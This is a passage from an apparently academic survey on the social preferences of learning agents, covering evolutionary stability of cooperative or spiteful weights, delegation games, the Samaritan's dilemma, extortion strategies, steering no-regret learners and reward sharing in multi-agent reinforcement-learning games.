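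The theorem also doesn't cover games with a few separate actions, where a small distortion may change nothing. In the example dilemma, weights below 1/4 have no effect. Nor does the theorem cover infinitely repeated games, which usually have so many equilibria that the effect of a slight change in preferences depends on which equilibrium the players move to.

### When nobody can see the stance

When weights are visible, agents with w = 0.5 can get 3 points from one another in the dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, and still defect against self-interested agents, who get 2 from everyone. Selection therefore favours w = 0.5 as long as agents with that weight coordinate on cooperation. No fixed weight achieves this in the example dilemma, because any weight that makes an agent cooperate with a cooperator also lets self-interested newcomers exploit it.

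If agents can't see each other's weights in the first of these dilemmas, a self-interested newcomer among cooperators with w = 0.5 gets 4 in every match, while the cooperators get 3 from one another. Selection favours the newcomer, and cooperation eventually collapses. Hidden spite fails in the quantity market for a similar reason. A rival that can't see an opponent's weight of −1/3 keeps bringing 1/3, so the spiteful agent earns 0.108 instead of the 0.111 it would earn with w = 0.

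Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, derive general results for randomly matched pairs. If players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in terms of actual payoffs, and every strict equilibrium, in which each player has only one best reply, is stable. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in both dilemmas, so no other outcome can be stable when players can't observe each other's preferences.

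The claim about efficiency is compatible with the quantity market, where visible weights of −1/3 leave both sellers worse off, because the two allow different newcomers. Dekel and colleagues allow a very wide range of preferences, while the owners above could choose only a single number. A more flexible newcomer could bring 3/8 against the spiteful incumbents, earning the same 0.094 as they do, but bring 1/4 against its own kind and earn 0.125, so it would spread. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that such newcomers, which mimic the incumbents when they meet them, undermine earlier findings that concern for others, or spite, can be stable. It adds that more elaborate strategies are harder to learn and carry out, which could protect simpler ones.

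Partial visibility may be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose cooperators with w = 0.5 recognise a self-interested opponent with probability p, and otherwise assume it is a fellow cooperator. In the dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, a rare self-interested newcomer then averages 4 − 2p, which is less than the cooperators' 3 if p is above one half. Heifetz and colleagues find, in their overconfidence example, that distorted preferences also survive when players receive only a noisy signal of each other's type. They don't have a general proof for noisy signals, because such games usually have many equilibria.

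An agent's stance can influence a rival that cannot observe it if the two interact repeatedly. Suppose an agent with w = −1/3 enters the quantity market against a self-interested rival, and each day both choose the best reply to the other's previous quantity. The rival never learns the newcomer's weight, but it sees a larger quantity and produces less in response. The newcomer earns 0.108 on the first day, when both respond to the old quantity of 1/3, and more than 0.111 on every later day. Hidden preferences are therefore most likely to remove the advantage of a distorted stance in brief encounters between strangers.

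### When similar agents meet more often

Random matching is a strong assumption for software. A vendor might sell the same pricing program to both shops in a town. A new program would then often meet copies of itself even when it is rare overall. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) study selection under this kind of matching when preferences are private. Their index of assortativity, σ, is the probability that a very rare type meets its own kind. It is 0 under random matching and 1 if each type meets only itself.

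Suppose everyone in the quantity market is self-interested and brings 1/3. A rare program that brings 0.3 earns 0.11 against these incumbents, slightly less than the 0.111 they earn against each other, but it earns 0.12 against a copy of itself. If σ is 0.25, it averages 0.1125, more than the incumbents, so self-interest is not stable.

Alger and Weibull find that selection instead favours agents that maximise

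(1 − κ) × (own payoff) + κ × (own payoff if the other player did the same).

κ is called the degree of morality because the second part resembles Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could want everyone to follow. The stable degree of morality equals σ. A rare newcomer that plays x among incumbents playing y meets a copy of itself with probability σ, so its average payoff is the expression above with κ = σ. Incumbents with this objective choose the action that would serve a newcomer best, so a newcomer can at most match their payoff. The result requires incumbents to have a single best reply in equilibrium, and it doesn't rule out newcomers that behave identically to them.

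In the quantity market, two agents with morality κ bring 1/(3 + κ) each, the same as two agents with a cooperation weight of w = κ. At σ = 0.25, each brings 0.308 and earns 0.118. Against a self-interested rival, however, an agent with w = 1 sells nothing, as the one-shot analysis showed, whereas an agent with κ = 1 brings 1/4 whatever the rival does, because 1/4 is the best quantity if both sellers bring it. The rival responds with 3/8, and the moral agent still earns 0.094. Selection under assortative matching can thus produce cooperation that is much harder to exploit than full concern for the other player's payoff.

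### Learning rules that displace selfish learning

In repeated games, where Heifetz and colleagues' theorem gives no clear prediction, an agent's stance can be part of how it learns. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulates pairs of agents that play a long repeated game, adjust their strategies slightly, and play again. A strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A selfish learner tries a small random change and keeps it if its own payoff rises.

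The rival rule, which McAvoy and colleagues call fairness-mediated team learning, has two aims. Sometimes it keeps a change only if the pair's total payoff rises, and at other times only if the gap between the two payoffs narrows. The probability that it aims for a higher total is

exp(−(payoff gap)²/(2s²)),

where s measures tolerance of inequality. With s = 0.1, the value in their main example, this probability is 100% when payoffs are equal, 61% at a gap of 0.1 and 1% at a gap of 0.3. A team learner therefore tries to improve the joint result when both are doing equally well, but turns to closing the gap when its partner gets ahead.

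In the main example, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating, and most ended in mutual defection. When one of the two was a team learner, most pairs cooperated. Starting from mutual defection, where payoffs are equal, the team learner accepts changes that raise the total payoff even though they lower its own. As it becomes more willing to cooperate while still resisting unequal results, it develops a strategy that rewards cooperation. Its selfish partner then gets a higher payoff by cooperating than by defecting.

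The agent needs to value both the total payoff and fairness. An agent that valued only the total tended to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected, and one that valued only fairness settled for equal but low payoffs. When the agent valued fairness and its own payoff instead of the total, the results were close to those of two selfish learners.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the rules themselves compete. Agents from a large population meet at random, and each stays with one partner while the two adjust their strategies. On a slower time scale, rules with higher average payoffs spread. The winner depends on how many learning steps agents get before selection compares them:

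- With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning wins, because the team learner's early sacrifices haven't yet paid off.
- Between about 20 and 60 steps, whichever rule is common enough at the start wins.
- Beyond about 60 steps, team learning takes over even from a small initial share. Their simulations of fully trained agents start it at one in a thousand.

Selfish learners can go extinct even though they never do worse than the team learners they are paired with. In a mostly selfish population, selfish learners usually meet one another and earn almost nothing, while a rare team learner gets its selfish partners to cooperate and earns more than average. Selection depends on average payoffs across the population, so team learners can spread despite earning slightly less than each selfish partner. On networks where agents interact only with a few neighbours, team learning may take over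 in fewer steps, because team learners in clusters benefit from one another.

The 60 steps would take about 60,000 rounds of play, because each step follows a game that lasts about 1,000 rounds on average. An owner who judged a pricing agent on a short trial could easily discard the rule that would have earned more in the end.

Team learning also displaced selfish learning in the stag hunt, although a pair could remain stuck when neither partner could raise the total payoff alone. It didn't always displace selfish learning in games where two selfish learners already reach the highest total. One such game is a version of the snowdrift game in which a player earns more by cooperating alone than from mutual defection, and taking turns gives the highest total. Team learning would make the players' shares more equal there, but equal shares give no advantage when selection is based on average payoffs.

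These results show that team learning can displace selfish learning, but not that it would withstand every alternative, because McAvoy and colleagues' evolutionary contests include only these two rules. They also chose the tolerance s for each game, usually to maximise the team learner's payoff against a selfish partner, although they report similar results with a single value for all games. A team learner must also be able to tell how a change would affect its partner's payoff, and a business rival might well keep its payoffs secret.

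McAvoy and colleagues find some support in an earlier experiment with German students, who played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a program. Against two of the programs, a student who cooperated more earned an extra third of a cent for every extra cent the program earned. One program gave both sides equal payoffs if the student always cooperated, and cooperation against it rose from 31% in the first three rounds to 85% in the last three. The other took most of the gains, and cooperation stayed at about a third. Purely selfish learners should have treated the two programs alike. But this difference in cooperation disappeared when people knew they were playing a computer, so human concern for fairness may do little to restrain or protect an agent that people recognise as software.

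### Serving an owner and cooperating with other agents

An owner's poor result may come from an agent that pursues the wrong aims, or from agents that serve their owners faithfully but work badly together. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, separate these problems. In a delegation game, each principal, such as a person or company, hands all decisions to one agent. The agents play according to their own objectives, and the principals receive the consequences. Four measures describe the situation, and any combination of values is possible:

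| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, from 0 (opposite) to 1 (identical) |
| Individual capability | How close an agent comes to its best reply, given what the others do |
| Collective alignment | How closely the agents' preferences match the preference for a higher group total |
| Collective capability | How far the agents improve on the worst result that their individual capabilities allow |

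In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. Congestion lowers the value to 3 each if both take the motorway, and to 0 each if both take the beachfront road. Suppose the passengers value the routes in the same way. Two cars that serve their passengers perfectly both take the motorway, because it is worth more whether the other car takes the motorway (3 rather than 2) or the beachfront road (6 rather than 0). The passengers then average 3, but they would average 4 if the cars took different roads.

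In this example, raising the cooperation weight increases collective alignment but reduces individual alignment. With the formulas that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, self-interested cars have an individual alignment of 1 and a collective alignment of about 0.35. When both cars have w = 0.5, individual alignment is about 0.79 and collective alignment is about 0.72. Taking different roads then becomes an equilibrium, and the average rises to 4. But the passenger on the beachfront gets 2 instead of 3, and would have done better with a self-interested car.

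Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the principals' total welfare can fall below its maximum. The limit tightens as agents become better aligned with their principals and more capable, individually and together. They also show that no single measure is enough to guarantee high welfare. Agents with perfect individual alignment and capability can still produce almost the worst possible result, as in a severe prisoner's dilemma. Collective alignment can also be arbitrarily close to 1 in a game whose only equilibrium is nearly as bad.

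Even perfect scores on individual alignment and both kinds of capability don't guarantee the highest total for the principals, because two agents may express their preferences on different scales. Suppose one plan gives the principals 3 and 0, and another gives them 1 and 4. If the first agent records its principal's payoffs at three times their size, its preferences still match its principal's, but the agents' combined score is 9 for the first plan and 7 for the second, so they choose the plan with the lower total for the principals. Their choice is still Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan would make one principal better off without making another worse off.

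In simulations of random games with about ten outcomes, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with each measure, and alignment affected it more than capability did, probably because coordination is easy in such small games. The measures are harder to apply when the full game is unknown. Samples of outcomes and payoffs gave good estimates of alignment but much less accurate estimates of capability. An observer who sees only what agents achieved doesn't know what they could have achieved. To distinguish individual from collective capability, the observer also needs to see the agents act both alone and together.

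Sourbut and colleagues don't model how principals respond to each other's choice of agents, and those responses caused the trouble in the quantity market. An owner in that market who picks w = −1/3 deliberately chooses an agent whose preferences differ from its own, and this raises its profit if the other owner doesn't do the same. A low individual alignment score may therefore reflect a strategy rather than a design error, and an auditor who corrected it for only one owner would lower that owner's profit.

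## How a known or adaptive stance can be exploited

In the previous section, owners profited by choosing agents whose weights changed how rivals behaved. A party can also profit from a stance that someone else has chosen. If it knows an agent is generous, it can arrange to need the agent's help, and if it knows how an agent learns, it can teach the agent to accept a bad deal.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

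Suppose two agents, a helper and a recipient, each have 90 credits to spend on computing. The recipient works on two days and the helper only on the second. An agent's payoff for a day is the logarithm of the credits it uses, so an extra credit adds more to the payoff when the agent is using few. The helper has a cooperation weight of w = 0.5. On the second day, the helper sees how many credits the recipient has left and can give the recipient some of its own.

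If the recipient spends 45 credits on the first day and saves 45, the helper gives it nothing. If the recipient spends all 90 on the first day, the helper gives it 30 on the second. The recipient values an outcome by adding the logarithms of the amounts it spends each day, which ranks outcomes by the product of those amounts. It therefore prefers to overspend, because 90 × 30 is more than 45 × 45. The helper is left with 60 credits instead of 90, and is worse off even after counting its concern for the recipient.

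Lagerlöf (2002), in *Efficiency-Enhancing Signalling in the Samaritan's Dilemma*, solves a model of this kind in which the second day counts slightly less than the first. If both days count equally, the helper gives a recipient with savings s an amount equal to (90w − s)/(1 + w), or nothing if that is negative. At w = 0.5, each credit saved reduces the gift by two-thirds of a credit, which Lagerlöf compares to a tax on saving. The recipient overspends if w is above 1/3.

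The result is also wasteful. With the same gift of 30, both agents would prefer the recipient to use 60 credits each day. But a recipient that saved 30 would receive only 10, because the helper can't commit to giving more.

The economist James Buchanan named this problem in a 1975 essay, reprinted as *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (2025). *Altruism and Time Consistency* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1988) analyses how one party can free-ride on another's concern, including when each cares about the other. In its two-period model, the outcome can depend on what the parties expect. Suppose both agents work on both days and decide at the same time how much to save. The helper has 200 credits and w = 0.5, and the recipient has 140 credits and w = 0. In one equilibrium, the recipient saves 70 credits and gets no help, and the helper uses 100 credits a day. In another, the recipient saves only 12.5, while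 the helper saves more, gives the recipient 30 and uses only 85 a day.

To exploit a helper, the recipient must know roughly how much weight the helper gives its welfare and expect the helper to respond to need. One defence is for the helper to decide first. In the original example, a helper that had to set its gift before the first day would give nothing, and the recipient would save 45. *Samaritan versus rotten kid* (Dijkstra, 2007) proves that deciding first gives an altruist its preferred outcome when the recipient's choices have no net effect on anyone else.

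Deciding last can work better when the recipient's choices do affect others. Suppose the helper has 120 credits, the recipient has 30, and both work on a single day. The recipient can take a shortcut that earns it 10 credits and loses the helper 20. A helper with w = 0.5 that decides last raises the recipient to a third of the combined credits. The recipient gets 50 without the shortcut and about 47 with it, so it doesn't take the shortcut. Economists call this result the rotten kid theorem. If the helper had already given the recipient 20 credits, the recipient would take the shortcut and have 60 rather than 50.

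Lindbeck and Weibull suggest compulsory saving as another remedy. Uncertainty about the recipient's need can also help. In an example from Lagerlöf, a poor recipient that squandered its money might be mistaken for a rich one and get only a little support, so it saves to show that it is poor. But if the helper thinks the recipient is at least as likely to be poor as rich, there is also an equilibrium in which both types squander.

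In a model with no final day, Barczyk and Kredler (2011), in *A Dynamic Model of Altruistically-Motivated Transfers*, find that waste begins long before any gift and that the donor's saving is also distorted. A rich donor won't give a poor recipient enough to become independent, because it expects the recipient to squander the money and return for more. In one equilibrium, the donor waits until the recipient has nothing left, which lets the donor control what the recipient spends.

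A helper could also refuse aid now to encourage better conduct later, which Buchanan called strategic courage. According to *Altruism and Strategic Courage*, more altruistic helpers are less likely to refuse. Altruists in repeated games also have difficulty punishing others.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run scores. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* classifies extortion as a zero-determinant strategy, one whose probabilities of cooperating satisfy a precise algebraic condition.

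The extorter sets its probability of cooperating according to what happened in the last round. Compare that probability with what it did in the last round, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a rate of cooperation between 0 and 1 can't keep rising or falling. The extorter chooses its probabilities so that the change after each round is proportional to

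(extorter's payoff − 1) − 3 × (target's payoff − 1),

where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection. This expression must therefore average zero as well. If X and Y are the average scores of the extorter and the target,

X − 1 = 3(Y − 1).

The extorter gets three times the target's gain over mutual defection, whatever strategy the target uses. In Press and Dyson's example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expression is multiplied by 1/26:

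| Last round | Value of the expression | Extorter's next probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the target cooperated | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

The target's best reply is to cooperate every time. The extorter then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and on average the extorter scores 3.73 and the target 1.91. The target scores 0.91 more than it would under mutual defection but 1.09 less than under mutual cooperation.

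The extorter needs to know the payoffs but not the target's strategy. It profits only if the game is long and the target learns to cooperate. If the target always defects, both players get only 1 point, so the target loses 0.91 points and the extorter loses 2.73. An extorter that is willing to adapt therefore has more to lose than its target if neither gives in.

Two extorters that both use a factor of 3 also end up with 1 point each, since no other pair of scores satisfies both equations. (Trained agents that can reshape each other's learning may escape this outcome, as the next section describes.) Tit for tat also limits an extorter to 1 point, because it makes the long-run scores equal.

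Whether extortion works also depends on the target's stance. Each point the target gains by cooperating brings the extorter 3 points, so a target that puts weight w on the extorter's payoff values the change at 1 + 3w. It refuses to cooperate only if w is below −1/3. Moderate spite therefore protects the target, while concern for the extorter makes it even more willing to cooperate.

A better defence would resist extortion without giving up cooperation. Strategies called friendly rivals cooperate with copies of themselves but never let an opponent outscore them in the long run. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search that found a small number of them among strategies that remember three rounds. One, called CAPRI, outcompeted other strategies in evolutionary simulations under a range of conditions. But in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's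 Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

### Misleading one's own agent

An owner can also influence a rival by giving its own agent false information. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who each give a learning agent private information, such as a production cost. The agents then play one another repeatedly. Each tries to do well according to the information it was given, without trying to punish or reward the others.

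One of their examples is the two-seller market with a production cost of 1/2 per unit. If both owners tell their agents the true cost, each agent learns to sell 1/6 and each owner earns 1/36. If one owner instead tells its agent that the cost is 3/8, that agent sells 1/4 and the rival's agent learns to cut back to 1/8. The first owner's true profit rises to 1/32, while the rival's falls to 1/64.

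| Reported costs | Quantities | True profits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.167 and 0.167 | 0.028 and 0.028 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 0.25 and 0.125 | 0.031 and 0.016 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.020 and 0.020 |

The last row is the equilibrium when both owners choose their reports strategically. Both earn less than if they had told the truth, as with the spiteful weights in the previous section.

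In a lopsided version of matching pennies, one user can raise their average payoff from 1/5 to 1/3 by misreporting. If both users misreport strategically, they get the same payoffs as they would have from reporting truthfully. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, misreporting makes both users better off, and one user's payoff rises from 2 points to nearly 3.

To find a profitable lie, a user must know enough about the other side's payoffs to predict what the agents' average play will converge to. Kolumbus and Nisan study games in which this can be worked out from theory, so their results don't cover games in which learning could lead to several outcomes.

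Restricting what users can report is one possible defence. In the market without production costs, neither owner can gain by misreporting if reported costs can't be negative. If an owner could report a cost of −1/4, its agent would sell 1/2 and its profit would rise from 0.111 to 0.125.

The incentive to misreport also depends on the rules of the game. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a person bidding directly has no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan find that users of learning agents do have a reason to misreport in second-price auctions, but prefer to be truthful in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids.

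### Steering a no-regret learner

Kolumbus and Nisan's agents are no-regret learners, a widely used class. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) defines regret as the total that the best fixed strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus what the learner earned. A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round approaches zero.

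An opponent can exploit such a learner by refusing to adapt. In the market without costs, a seller could bring 1/2 every day, and a no-regret rival would learn to bring roughly 1/4. The stubborn seller would then earn 0.125 and the learner 0.0625, compared with 0.111 each in the usual equilibrium. The 0.125 is the seller's Stackelberg payoff, the most it can earn by committing first and letting the other player respond.

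Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that, under mild assumptions, an opponent can always secure at least its Stackelberg payoff against a no-regret learner. The opponent can't get more if the learner has only two actions, but sometimes can if the learner has more than two and is "mean-based", meaning that it rarely plays actions that have done much worse so far than the best one.

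The table gives an example, with the opponent's payoff first in each cell.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg payoff is 0. The opponent wants the learner to play right, but right is a best reply only if the opponent plays up at least half the time, and playing up that often cancels out all its gains.

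Now suppose the learner always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. The opponent plays up for 500 rounds, and left builds up a total of 50. The opponent then switches to down, and left loses its lead after 50 rounds. Middle is the best reply to down, but its total is far below zero from the first 500 rounds. So the learner plays right for the remaining 450 rounds, and the opponent earns 2 in each, for an average of 0.9 over the whole game.

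The learner finishes with a total of 0, and no fixed action would have earned more, so it has no regret. But it would have earned 450 more by playing middle whenever it played right. This shortfall is called swap regret. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner also keeps its swap regret low, its opponent can't get more than the Stackelberg payoff.

The opponent in this example knew the learner's payoffs and how it learned. An opponent without that knowledge has to experiment, and *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* considers learners that accept limited regret to counter such probing. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that finding the best plan against mean-based learners can also be computationally hard. That offers limited protection, since a simple two-stage plan was enough here.

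Strategic play gains little extra in some games. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) finds that, in a matching-pennies example, the extra gain from strategic play grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the extra gain per round shrinks towards zero.

### Paying to change others' payoffs

A manipulator can also get other players to behave as it wants by changing their payoffs. *Playing Coopetitive Polymatrix Games with Small Manipulation Cost* (Mahesh, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) studies three players who mix cooperation with competition. In a polymatrix game, each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games with each of the others. The manipulator can change the others' payoffs in their games with it, but not in their games with each other. It usually aims to finish with the highest score.

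The manipulator incurs a penalty for each opponent in every round, equal to the largest change it makes to any of that opponent's payoffs. The manipulator must know the original payoffs, while the opponents see only what they earn. The main results assume that if one action is best for an opponent in every round, the opponent eventually plays it almost all the time. No-regret learners meet this condition.

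Suppose three agents play the example prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Without manipulation, everyone defects and gets 2 points, 1 from each game. The manipulator keeps defecting but raises each opponent's payoff for cooperating with it from 0 to 1.6, and lowers the payoff for defecting from 1 to −0.5. Cooperation is then each opponent's best choice whatever the other one does. The manipulator collects 10 points and gives 3.2 to the opponents, leaving 6.8, while each opponent gets 4.6. All three do better than under mutual defection, but the manipulator gains most.

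Mahesh and colleagues calculate the cost separately for each game and don't prove a bound that covers all of them. The table lists the limits that the costs and payoffs approach as the manipulator reduces its incentives toward the minimum that works.

| Game | Manipulator's cost per round | Manipulator's payoff after costs | Others' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 7 | 4.5 each |
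| Choosing campsites far from the others | 0 | 12 | 6 each |
| Investing in electric or petrol cars | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 each |
| Three friends choosing an event | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 and 3 |

A tiny bonus is enough to manipulate the campsite game because camping directly opposite the manipulator already ties for each opponent's best choice. For the car game, Mahesh and colleagues allow a total cost as low as 0.5, but at that cost a manufacturer would still choose petrol if the other chose electric. The total must exceed 1.5 to prevent this.

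If a winning plan of this type exists, the manipulator can find it efficiently by solving a series of linear problems. When beating both opponents at once requires too large a sacrifice, the manipulator may be able to favour one for half the game and the other for the rest, provided both are no-regret players. The same approach can serve other aims, such as raising the lowest payoff among the three players.

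In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma against standard learning algorithms, the manipulator won every 100-round game. It led by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 points a round, compared with at most 0.06 when it defected without changing any payoffs. In the car game against two slow learners, it won only 68% of the time, so the long-run guarantees may be of little use in a short contest.

A slightly spiteful opponent could defeat the manipulation, though Mahesh and colleagues don't study how opponents might defend themselves. With the payoffs above, an opponent that defects loses only 0.1 but reduces the manipulator's payoff by 4, which leaves the manipulator with the lower payoff. A weight of −0.03 on the manipulator's payoff is enough to make defecting worthwhile. The manipulator could offer more to prevent this, but its lead would shrink.

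### Responsiveness and reciprocity

An agent that ignores what others do is hard to steer, but others can't persuade it to cooperate either. The table compares average scores against an extorter with a factor of 3 and against tit for tat in a long prisoner's dilemma without errors.

| Player | Score against the extorter | Score against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| Patient learner that anticipates the opponent's reactions | 1.91 | 3 |
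| No-regret learner | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 3 |

The no-regret learner can't be extorted because it takes the opponent's moves as given. Defecting would have earned more in every round, so it learns to defect. For the same reason, it never learns that tit for tat would reward its cooperation. The patient learner does discover that cooperating earns more over time, but this also leads it to give in to the extorter.

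Tit for tat responds to its opponent but doesn't learn to accept a smaller share. Against an extorter that won't back down, it ends up in a standoff and earns 0.91 less than it would by giving in. The helper in the Samaritan's dilemma faces a similar tradeoff. Committing to give nothing stops the recipient from overspending, but the helper then can't respond if the recipient loses its credits through bad luck.

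## Simulations with reinforcement-learning agents

The models so far represent an agent's behaviour with a few numbers, such as a quantity or a probability of cooperating. Reinforcement-learning researchers often use small video games instead, in which agents move around a grid and collect apples for reward. Nobody tells the agents which behaviour counts as cooperation. They have to learn by trial and error how the game works and how to deal with one another.

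Two of these games are standard tests. In Clean Up, which Xu and colleagues used, apples stop growing unless some agents stop harvesting to clean the river. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. The agent that takes the last apple gets the reward for it, but the whole group loses the patch. In many versions, agents can fire a beam that fines another agent or removes it for a while.

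Cooperation in these games is a matter of degree. Willis and colleagues found that their selfish agents in Clean Up also cleaned the river, but the cooperative agents usually started cleaning at a lower level of pollution. Cooperation also takes skill, because at least two agents had to clean at the same time to reduce the pollution. A low group score can therefore mean that the agents are selfish or that they haven't learned to play well.

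### How much reward agents must share

In a one-shot game, the self-interest level can be calculated from the payoffs. Clean Up has too many possible policies to list, so Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training agents under a reward-sharing contract. They look for the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while the group's result stays close to the best it achieves at any share.

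The researchers began training with one agent and added others until there were seven, the full number in both Clean Up and Commons Harvest. During this stage, each agent kept all its reward. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches because each agent bore a smaller share of the loss from overharvesting.

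The researchers then introduced sharing and increased it in nine steps, training the agents for 9,000 episodes at each step. This is a demanding test because the agents start with selfish habits. If they still end up cooperating, selfish play is probably no longer stable.

The table lists the group's average total reward near the critical point, with the standard deviation across the five runs in brackets. When each of the seven agents retains a share s of its reward, it gives every other agent's reward a weight of w = (1 − s)/(6s).

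| Retained share s | Weight w | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 208 (231) | not listed |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | not listed | 4,313 (504) |

In Commons Harvest, the reward rose from 208 to 540 as the share fell from 0.46 to 0.29. At 0.46, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so some runs had probably recovered while others were still stripping the patches. At 0.29, all five runs had recovered.

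Willis and colleagues used Dunnett's test to decide which shares were good enough. The test compares several averages with a single reference, here the best one. They counted a share as worse if a gap that large would arise by chance less than 10% of the time. This puts the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. Agents therefore need to put a weight between 1/3 and 0.4 on every other agent in Commons Harvest, and between 0.4 and 0.5 in Clean Up.

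The difference between the two games depends on the significance cutoff. In Clean Up, the test rejected a share of 0.29 with a p-value of 0.06, so the more common cutoff of 0.05 would have given both games the same range. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that more runs or longer training might change the estimates.

Agents at the later steps had also trained for longer in total, which might have improved their results regardless of sharing. A separate experiment makes this less likely. It put agents that had only played alone straight into full groups. They never learned to cooperate without sharing, but they did at the estimated self-interest level, and they learned more slowly when they kept slightly more for themselves. As in the one-shot games, less concern for others is enough when agents don't start out in a selfish equilibrium.

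In both games, agents trained at the self-interest level did better than agents trained on the group's total reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent learns more easily when its reward depends more on its own actions. But the agents still coordinated poorly. Even when the seven agents in Commons Harvest shared all rewards equally, they collected less in total than one agent could alone, so each would have earned more if six of them had waited in an empty corner while the seventh harvested.

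The third game, Externality Mushrooms, has no self-interest level because it turned out not to be a social dilemma. Its five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give the eater a reward of 1, or green ones, which give a reward of 2 split among everyone. Blue mushrooms reward only the other agents, and orange ones destroy red ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of that colour grow. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's total, and among fixed policies the total was highest when one agent defected.

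Green mushrooms are the better choice even for a selfish agent, because it benefits when others later eat the extra ones. Agents that met all the others at once never learned this and ate almost only red mushrooms, while agents that met the others one at a time did learn it. A researcher who saw only the first group could easily have mistaken its failure to learn for a conflict of interest.

### Fixed stances in trained groups

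*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, an early experiment with fixed stances, used the target angles and penalties described earlier. The angles ranged from 0 degrees (all the reward for oneself) through 45 (an equal division) to 90 (everything for the others). McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew groups of five from them to play. In some populations all the agents had the same angle, while in others their angles varied around an average. The table lists the average total reward per group.

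| Population | HarvestPatch (a version of Commons Harvest) | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

In Clean Up, the mixed population with an average of 75 degrees collected more than three times as much as the uniform population at 90 degrees. McKee and colleagues take results like this as evidence that diversity is valuable. But the two populations also differ in their average angle, and there was no uniform population at 75 degrees for comparison. Mixed and uniform populations share only one average, 45 degrees, and mixing made little difference there. The researchers also chose the size of the penalty by testing populations at 90 degrees, which may have disadvantaged the other populations. In both games, the uniform population at 90 degrees concentrated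 its rewards in a few agents.

Concern for others can thus raise the total and still leave some agents with almost nothing. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which is dated 2026 but formatted for a 2022 conference, adds a preference for equality. Each agent maximises

(a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where "own" and "other's" are future rewards. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ give more weight to whichever agent has less. (The paper puts the point of no concern for equality at ρ = 0, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

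In Clean Up, Wei and colleagues used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these values, an agent values a point for the other agent 2.3 times as much as a point for itself when both expect the same reward. This weight rises to about 4.1 if the agent expects twice as much reward as the other and falls to about 1.3 if it expects half as much.

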